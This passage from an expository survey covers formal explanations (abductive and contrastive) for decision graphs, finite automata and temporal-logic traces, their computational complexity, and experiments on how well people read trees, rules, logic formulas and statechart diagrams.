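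Both answers are correct, but the one using features outside the path may confuse a reader looking at the drawing. Izza and colleagues therefore allow only features on the path. They also keep the path's conditions instead of the input's exact values. "Income below 30,000" is more informative than "income of 21,350", and it applies to everyone whose input follows the same path.

The search is valid only because the definition of a decision graph rules out paths that no input can follow. If a path required an age below 30 and later an age above 40, the search could reach a 0 through it and report that age mattered when it did not.

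Huang and colleagues tested the method on 45 public datasets, using binary decision diagrams for 11 of them and decision trees of depth 6 or less for the rest. For each input, their program listed all the explanations of both kinds in at most a tenth of a second, calling a SAT solver once per explanation. The last two columns give the average length of an explanation as a share of all features.

| Dataset | Features | Nodes | Explanations per input | Abductive | Contrastive |
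|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (tree) | 180 | 61 | 10 | 3% | 2% |
| Bank customers (tree) | 19 | 113 | 18 | 33% | 12% |
| Votes in the US House (tree) | 16 | 49 | 9 | 25% | 13% |
| Tic-tac-toe (tree) | 9 | 69 | 9 | 51% | 20% |
| SPECT (diagram) | 22 | 284 | 11 | 22% | 14% |
| Parity (diagram) | 10 | 71 | 8 | 59% | 14% |

Most abductive explanations were short, with about four to six features. But a customer of the bank could receive any of several equally valid explanations, and one input had 38. The models were also small, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

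### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

The method above finds an explanation without unnecessary features, but not necessarily the shortest one. Finding the shortest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives a short proof, which can be pictured as a map of towns and roads with one 0/1 feature per town. The tree tests the towns one by one until it finds a 0. It then tests the neighbours of that town that it has not yet tested, and outputs yes only if they are all 1. It also outputs yes if no town is 0.

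For the input that assigns 1 to every town, fixing a set of towns guarantees a yes exactly when every road has a fixed town on at least one end. Otherwise, both ends of some road could be 0. The shortest explanation is therefore the smallest set of towns that touches every road. Finding this set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, and the tree is small enough to build quickly for any map.

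The smallest change to the input that alters the output is much easier to find. A program can work up from the terminal nodes, calculating for each node the fewest features that must change to reach another class from there. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared several such questions for three kinds of model with yes/no features. The graphs they studied are free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees and test no feature twice on a path.

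| Question | Graphs | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does this set of features guarantee the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

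Barceló and colleagues suggest that one kind of model is more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is easier to answer about the first kind. They measure difficulty by the work a computer must do in the worst case, and they do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. By this standard, graphs are more interpretable than neural networks on all four questions, but whether they are more interpretable than linear models depends on the question. For Huang and colleagues' models, one could list all the explanations and pick the shortest.

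Sometimes even the shortest explanation is too long to be useful. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore accepts a set of features as an explanation if fixing them gives the same output with a high enough probability, such as 90 per cent, when the other features take random values. This weaker guarantee can make an explanation uninformative. In the rule with ten pairs, 94 per cent of all inputs get a yes, so at a threshold of 90 per cent the shortest explanation of a yes contains no features, and the reader learns only that yes is the usual answer.

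The shortest explanation is also hard to find under the weaker guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the problem is intractable for trees in general. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the shortest explanation of a tree is hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Izza, Huang and colleagues instead look for sets from which no single feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and for trees they can find these in polynomial time. Removing two features at once might still preserve the guarantee, because the probability can fall when one feature is freed and rise again when another is freed. In their experiments, this seldom happened.

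### Dropping letters from a word

The path through an automaton can mislead, just as the path through a decision graph can. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, describe an automaton that accepts every five-letter word with a b in the third position. The third letter alone is therefore an abductive explanation for why it accepts bbbbb. A reader who traces the run would naturally give the first two letters as the reason, because the automaton reaches an accepting state after reading them and stays there. Those two letters are also an abductive explanation, but a longer one than the third letter.

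Here the features are the positions in the word. In the basic version of the method, a free position may hold any single letter, so the automaton is compared only on words of the same length. Their main example uses the letters a to z and accepts four kinds of word:

- abc followed by one or more d's
- ab, then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's
- b, then one or more c's, then da
- b followed by one or more c's

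To explain why the automaton rejects accc, the algorithm replaces each letter in turn with a wildcard (?). If the automaton still rejects every word that fits the pattern, the algorithm keeps the wildcard. Otherwise, it restores the letter.

| Pattern | Accepted word that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ?ccc | bccc | restore the a |
| a?cc | none | drop the second letter |
| a??c | none | drop the third letter |
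| a??? | abcd | restore the last c |

The explanation is {1, 4}, since the automaton rejects every four-letter word that begins with a and ends with c. Going through the letters from right to left gives the other abductive explanation, {1, 2}. The contrastive explanations are {1}, because changing the first letter can give bccc, and {2, 4}, because changing the second and fourth can give abcd, both of which the automaton accepts. The third letter is in none of these explanations.

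To check a pattern, a program can track all the states the automaton might be in. From each of these states, it follows one edge for a fixed letter and every edge for a wildcard. If only rejecting states remain at the end, the automaton rejects every word that fits the pattern. With m states, an alphabet of |Σ| letters and a word of n letters, one check takes at most about |Σ| × m × n steps. The algorithm makes n checks, so its running time is O(|Σ|mn²). For 26 letters, 10 states and a word of 100 letters, that is about 2.6 million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

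The explanation also depends on what may replace a free letter. The automaton rejects ceccd, and if the length is fixed, the e in second position guarantees this. If any nonempty string may replace each free letter, the e alone is not enough, because abeeee also fits the pattern and the automaton accepts it. One explanation is then the e together with the c after it. For someone who wants to know what is wrong with the word, "it contains ec" may be the more natural answer.

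### Listing all the explanations of a word

Because a word can have several explanations, Cuartas Granada and colleagues also list all of them, using the duality. Their program proposes a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations found so far and tests whether changing those positions can alter the output. For accc, the run goes like this:

1. No explanations are known yet, so the program proposes the empty set. Changing nothing alters nothing, so it drops letters and finds the abductive explanation {1, 4}.
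2. It proposes {1}, which can alter the output and is therefore a contrastive explanation.
3. It proposes {4}, which cannot alter the output. Dropping letters while leaving position 4 free gives the abductive explanation {1, 2}.
4. It proposes {2, 4}, which is a contrastive explanation. No other candidates remain, so the list is complete.

The number of explanations can grow exponentially, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested whether computing them is practical. They measured speed, with a limit of 600 seconds per run, but did not test whether the explanations are meaningful to people.

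| Test | Automata | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Packet inspection | one automaton for 98 signatures used to detect malicious file transfers | 4 to 2,557 symbols |
| Random patterns | 64 automata that look for random strings | 100 to 1,000 symbols |
| DNA | automata for known motifs (recurring patterns) | 810 real sequences of 62 to 2,000 letters |
| Mazes | 861 mazes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells | five rejected routes per maze |

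On average, runs that finished took about 20 seconds and found 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations. About 1,000 maze problems reached the time limit. The packet inspection automaton has 30,590 states, and the researchers left it nondeterministic (a symbol may lead to several next states) because their software could not convert it to a DFA. The method still worked well on it, although the proof of its running time covers only DFAs. Looking first for single letters that can alter the output greatly sped up these runs. It also sped up the DNA runs, but not the maze runs.

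The hardest cases included long words that do not contain a random pattern. An explanation must rule out the pattern at every position where it could occur, and there are many ways to do this. In the unfinished runs on such words, the program had found more than 50,000 abductive explanations on average.

Nobody can read 50,000 explanations, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues summarise them by scoring each position by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. In accc, the first letter scores 1, the second and fourth score 0.5, and the third scores 0. The score ignores how long the explanations are, although they call it an unbiased measure of influence. In their maze example, a route of 13 steps has eight abductive explanations. The last step alone guarantees rejection, because no 13-step route that ends with a move to the right reaches the exit correctly. This step scores only 0.125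 because it appears in just one of the eight explanations. Step 11 scores 0.625, although it never guarantees rejection alone.

### Why edit distance is not enough

Shvo and colleagues explained a rejected trace by the fewest edits that would make the automaton accept it. If the only edits allowed are replacements, this gives a contrastive explanation of the smallest size. For accc it gives {1}, which leaves out that changing the second and fourth letters would also work. It also shows only how to change the result, not why the automaton rejected the word.

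The two answers can differ greatly in length. Suppose an automaton accepts words that contain five a's in a row, and the input is ten b's. We must replace at least five letters to get the word accepted. But fixing the b's in positions 5 and 10 is enough to guarantee rejection, because it leaves at most four free letters in a row. (The paper's proof fixes the letters in positions 1 and 5 instead, a small mistake, because positions 6 to 10 could then all become a's.) In general, for a pattern of n a's and a word of 2n b's, the edit distance is n, while the abductive explanation still has two letters.

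### Rules in temporal logic

In many event records, several things can be true at once, and the rule a trace should follow is a formula rather than an automaton. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) extends both kinds of explanation to such formulas. It fixes and frees observations instead of letters, where each observation records whether an event happened at a certain time.

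Their example is a delivery robot that must eventually make a delivery after every request and must charge immediately after every low-battery warning. In a two-step trace, the robot receives a request at step 1, then another request and a low-battery warning at step 2. It never delivers or charges. The warning at step 2 is by itself an abductive explanation of the violation, because the trace ends there and leaves no time to charge. One contrastive explanation consists of the warning and the missing delivery at step 2. Removing the warning and adding the delivery would satisfy both rules, but neither change would be enough alone.

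Fionda and colleagues prove that the duality still holds, and that their contrastive explanations are the same as the causes of a violation in Meng and Alrajeh's 2025 theory. But the computation is harder than for automata. Checking whether a set of observations guarantees the result takes polynomial time for a DFA but is coNP-complete for a formula, which can be much shorter than the equivalent DFA.

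They tested their program on 3,422 problems from six real event logs, including one of hospital patients with sepsis, using rules learned from the same logs. Within ten seconds of computing time per problem, it found all the explanations for about 31 per cent of them. It usually found a first explanation quickly, taking 0.09 seconds on average for an abductive one and about a second for a contrastive one. Among the finished problems, the median length was 4 to 6 observations for abductive explanations and 12 to 20 for contrastive ones, depending on the log. The median number of abductive explanations per trace ranged from 12 to 177, so here too someone has to choose which to show.

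### Small diagrams and short explanations

The size of a diagram does not determine the length of its explanations. The table compares four languages over the letters a and b, using words whose length is fixed at 20 letters.

| Accepted words | States in the smallest DFA | Word to explain | Letters in an abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| first letter is a | 3 | any | 1 |
| tenth letter from the end is a | 1,024 | any | 1 |
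| five a's in a row | 6 | all b's | 4 |
| even number of a's | 2 | any | 20 |

Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the language in the second row to argue that automata need explanations. As with the words whose second-to-last letter is b, the automaton's states must record the most recent letters. This takes 2ⁿ states for the nth letter from the end, and 2¹⁰ here. The diagram is too large to read, but a single letter explains each decision because no other letter affects it.

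In the even-number automaton, by contrast, changing any letter from a to b, or from b to a, changes the number of a's by one and so reverses the decision. Every position is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself. An abductive explanation must contain at least one position from each contrastive explanation, so the only abductive explanation is the whole word. This does not help a reader understand why the automaton accepts, for example, a word of 20 letters.

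A person would explain the decision by saying, for example, that the word has eight a's. This is short and correct, but neither kind of explanation can express it because it is not a set of letters. The state names "even so far" and "odd so far" can express it. For this language, the diagram explains the decision better than any list of positions, but for the language with 1,024 states, the list is better.

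An explanation can also be long because it has to hold for inputs that never occur. The coffee automaton of Shvo and colleagues accepts the route B, H2, H1, coffee. It would reject the route if B or H2 were replaced with a restroom, H1 with office A, or the coffee machine with anything else, so the only abductive explanation contains all four places. But on the routes that agents in that building can take, reaching the coffee machine is enough for acceptance. If the explanation had to hold only for those routes, a restriction that a second automaton could enforce, the coffee machine alone would be an explanation.

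## Whether people can read these models

A drawing, a list of positions and a logical formula can all describe the same automaton correctly, but only an experiment with readers can show which people understand. Researchers who call their models interpretable seldom run such experiments. Shvo and colleagues left the usability of DISC's automata to a separate study, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured how quickly their program finds explanations but not how people understand them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed rules in temporal logic are interpretable. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested it with readers.

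The definition of an interpretable model in Schwalbe and Finzel's survey excludes structures that are too complex for the person "at hand". By that definition, whether an automaton is interpretable depends on the person reading it as well as on the automaton.

### What counts as a test

The simplest test is to give people a model and an input and ask for the output. Harder tasks are to explain an output, say what would have to change to alter it, find a fault, or decide whether two models always agree. Experimenters can record how many answers are correct and how long they take. They often also ask how clear the model seemed or how confident people felt, but those ratings measure people's impressions, which may not match how well they did on the tasks.

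Measured accuracy also depends on which participants the analysis includes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes six experiments with 100 recruits each. The analysis excludes everyone who failed the practice questions, which may raise the accuracy, according to the paper. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing two kinds of explanation, but the results then provide little evidence of how many people could use either.

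A more demanding test is whether reading the model makes people better at the task themselves. Schwalbe and Finzel mention this as the goal of "ultra-strong machine learning" and cite experiments with learned logic programs.

### Trees, tables and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave the three formats to business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one rule applies to each case. A DFA's transition table has the same property, so it may be easier to use than a drawing of the automaton, at least for following a single word.

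The most detailed results are for decision trees. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves, on a subject the respondents knew. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question. These 52 included 19 data-mining experts and 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course.

| Task | Experts: correct | Students: correct |
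|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain a classification | 96% | 83% |
| Discover something new about unusual cases | 89% | 64% |

The two groups did equally well on a fourth task, checking whether the tree agreed with a known rule. The experts took a median of 13 seconds to classify a case, and the students took about two seconds longer. Nearly everyone could simulate these trees, but that ability is evidently a poor predictor of what else a reader can do with a tree. An experiment that tested only whether readers could work out a tree's output would have missed most of the difference between the groups.

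Piltaver and colleagues also varied the trees systematically. People slowed down most when they had to read further down the tree to answer the question. In the classification task, having to read further significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect on time. But when respondents rated how easy whole trees were to understand, their average ratings closely followed the number of leaves (a correlation of 0.97 over 11 trees, against 0.57 for the tree's depth).

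This fits the earlier argument that letting branches rejoin simplifies the overview of a decision graph but not the path of a single input, although the respondents saw only trees. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) compared how compactly decision diagrams and tables represent rules on two credit-scoring datasets, but not how well people read either format.

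Trees can also lead readers to infer more than they show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people on explanations of decision trees and of logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of features. Four questions were about information in the explanation and four were about information it left out. On the questions about missing information, people were right more often about logistic regression than about trees. Readers of a learned automaton could easily make a similar mistake, for example by taking a missing edge to mean that a step is impossible.

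The evidence is weaker for Bayesian networks. Alex Freitas's 2014 review of comprehensible classifiers includes them among five types of model, but Piltaver and colleagues describe the review as based on expert judgement. Its arguments may be good, but we cannot learn from them how often a doctor would misread an arrow in a network.

### Checking all possible runs

Someone who can follow one run through a model may still not know what the model allows in general. Siu and colleagues tested the second, harder skill with signal temporal logic. A rule in this logic might require a robot to stay out of an area for the first 10 steps and reach a flag by step 20.

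The 62 participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether the rules allowed a loss, or whether no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases, some shown as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

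Participants preferred the English text, but they were not significantly more accurate with it than with the formulas or the trees. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask readers which format they like. It also means that unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem.

People usually recognized when the rules guaranteed a win but usually missed when they allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

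Participants who were more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score a little higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28. But the 13 who knew these methods well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News that even specialists aren't quite trained for this kind of checking, and that the rule sets were much shorter than those of any real system.

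In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. The game was simpler and the only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Some of the 55 participants only judged the rules. The others also had to draw three winning routes on the map before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one group of those who drew routes, a program checked that each route obeyed the rules.

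| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time. These figures exclude eight people who gave up, so accuracy among everyone who tried may be lower.

The routes people drew help explain why the exercise failed. When the rules allowed a loss, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to produce three correct examples, but then wrongly concluded that all routes would win. A single losing route would disprove that conclusion, however many winning routes they drew. One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

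Judging a single run seems to be easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how students and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic. In one task, participants judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though people were again less reliable when the right answer was no. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in the earlier study had some training in the logic and the task had only two possible answers.

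### Diagrams of states

The UML statechart is the closest thing to an automaton in these experiments. It is a diagram that software engineers draw to specify how a program moves between states. Unlike the automata in this field, statecharts can have composite states, which are boxes that contain other states. An edge that leaves the box applies to every state inside it, so if ten states all lead to "off" when someone presses the power button, one edge from the box can replace ten.

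The evidence that nesting states inside composite states makes diagrams easier to read is surprisingly weak. In early experiments, José Cruz-Lemus and others found that the number of composite states had no apparent effect. They thought this was suspicious, so they ran a new experiment and a replication. *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams* (2005) reports that the results confirmed "to some extent" that nesting helps. Their later paper, *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (2009), combined five experiments, and the overall result was still inconclusive.

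None of the experiments described so far used a learned automaton, a decision graph with shared nodes or a policy graph. The tree experiments are the most relevant to decision graphs, because a tree is a special case of a decision graph. The temporal-logic experiments concern sets of traces, as automata do, but they used rules written for the experiments. The statechart experiments used diagrams of states and transitions, but a person had designed them and named every state. A learner returns numbered states in no particular arrangement, so its automata are probably harder to read than statecharts of the same size.

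### Size, layout, names and training

Many learned automata are larger than anything in the tree experiments. The biggest tree Piltaver and colleagues used had 20 nodes and therefore 19 edges. DISC's automata for StarCraft averaged fewer than nine states but 37 edges, so counting only its states can make such a model look much simpler than it is.

Traces are also longer than paths in a tree. The questions in the tree experiments required reading down at most seven levels, while the average trace in the Crystal Island data has 53 symbols. A reader who takes the wrong edge once in a hundred steps would have a 59 per cent chance of following a trace of that length correctly, even in an automaton with only three states.

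Any tree can be drawn without crossing edges, but an automaton in which five states are all connected to each other can't. Helen Purchase found in 1997 that crossings hindered readers of abstract graphs more than any other layout feature she tested. A layout program can reduce the number of crossings, and one can also combine parallel edges into one edge with several labels. Neither change affects what the automaton accepts.

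Piltaver and colleagues studied other aspects of presentation by asking people to compare pairs of trees. A score of 1 meant the first tree was slightly easier to understand, 2 that it was easier, and 3 that it was much easier.

| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drawing with colours and charts, rather than plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves, rather than 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names, rather than random ones | 1.54 |
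| Drawing with colours and charts, rather than a plain drawing | 1.1 |
| Branches in a sensible order, rather than a random one | 0.56 |

The respondents may prefer colours and charts partly out of habit, because they had already answered many questions about trees drawn in that style. More importantly, all these scores are opinions. Meaningful names are probably easier to work with than random ones, but the experiment did not measure how much time they save or how much they improve accuracy.

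Names can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter, in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z read formal statements about real things and tended to reason from what they knew about those things rather than from the statements. Similarly, a reader might assume that a robot in a learned state called "grasp" is holding something, even if it sometimes passes through that state without holding anything. If the state had only a number, the reader would have to look at its edges to interpret it.

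Experience matters too, but it is not clear what kind. In Vinter's experiments, years of practice with formal methods predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that auditors, quality inspectors or lawyers might be better at this kind of checking because they are used to looking for ways to break rules.

### Letting a program read the diagram

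Hammerschmidt and colleagues point out that people can use a model checker to answer questions about a large automaton instead of reading its diagram by eye. Shvo and colleagues suggest limiting explanations to a small vocabulary of relevant symbols.

This is a strong reply because a program can search exhaustively for a losing plan. The participants in the capture-the-flag experiments had to do that search in their heads, and they tended to stop at the first winning plan.

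However, someone has to write the question, and a person who writes it in temporal logic may misunderstand the formula. The program will then correctly answer a question the person didn't mean to ask. Hurley and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need. In their game, "reach the goal without being caught" was easy to state precisely, but they chose it to represent wishes that are harder to state, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". A program can't check a wish until someone has expressed it as a formula.

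A better interface may reduce the first problem. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a test of ASQ-IT, which lets people ask about an agent's behaviour by building queries in a simple logic. Participants' success rate on every question was significantly above the threshold the researchers had set. Some had trouble with constraints and the syntax for relations between agents, but many said the system became easier with use. Participants interpreted and wrote short queries, which is easier than judging everything a set of rules allows.

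The second problem requires a different division of labour, in which the program finds unusual cases and a person judges them one at a time. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the rules, and Hurley and colleagues propose generating runs that only just satisfy the rules. Automata suit this approach because a program can easily list words they accept. For example, the faulty automaton learned from only four words of the even-number language has b, ab and bb as its shortest accepted words. Anyone who wanted an even number of a's can see that it should not accept ab.
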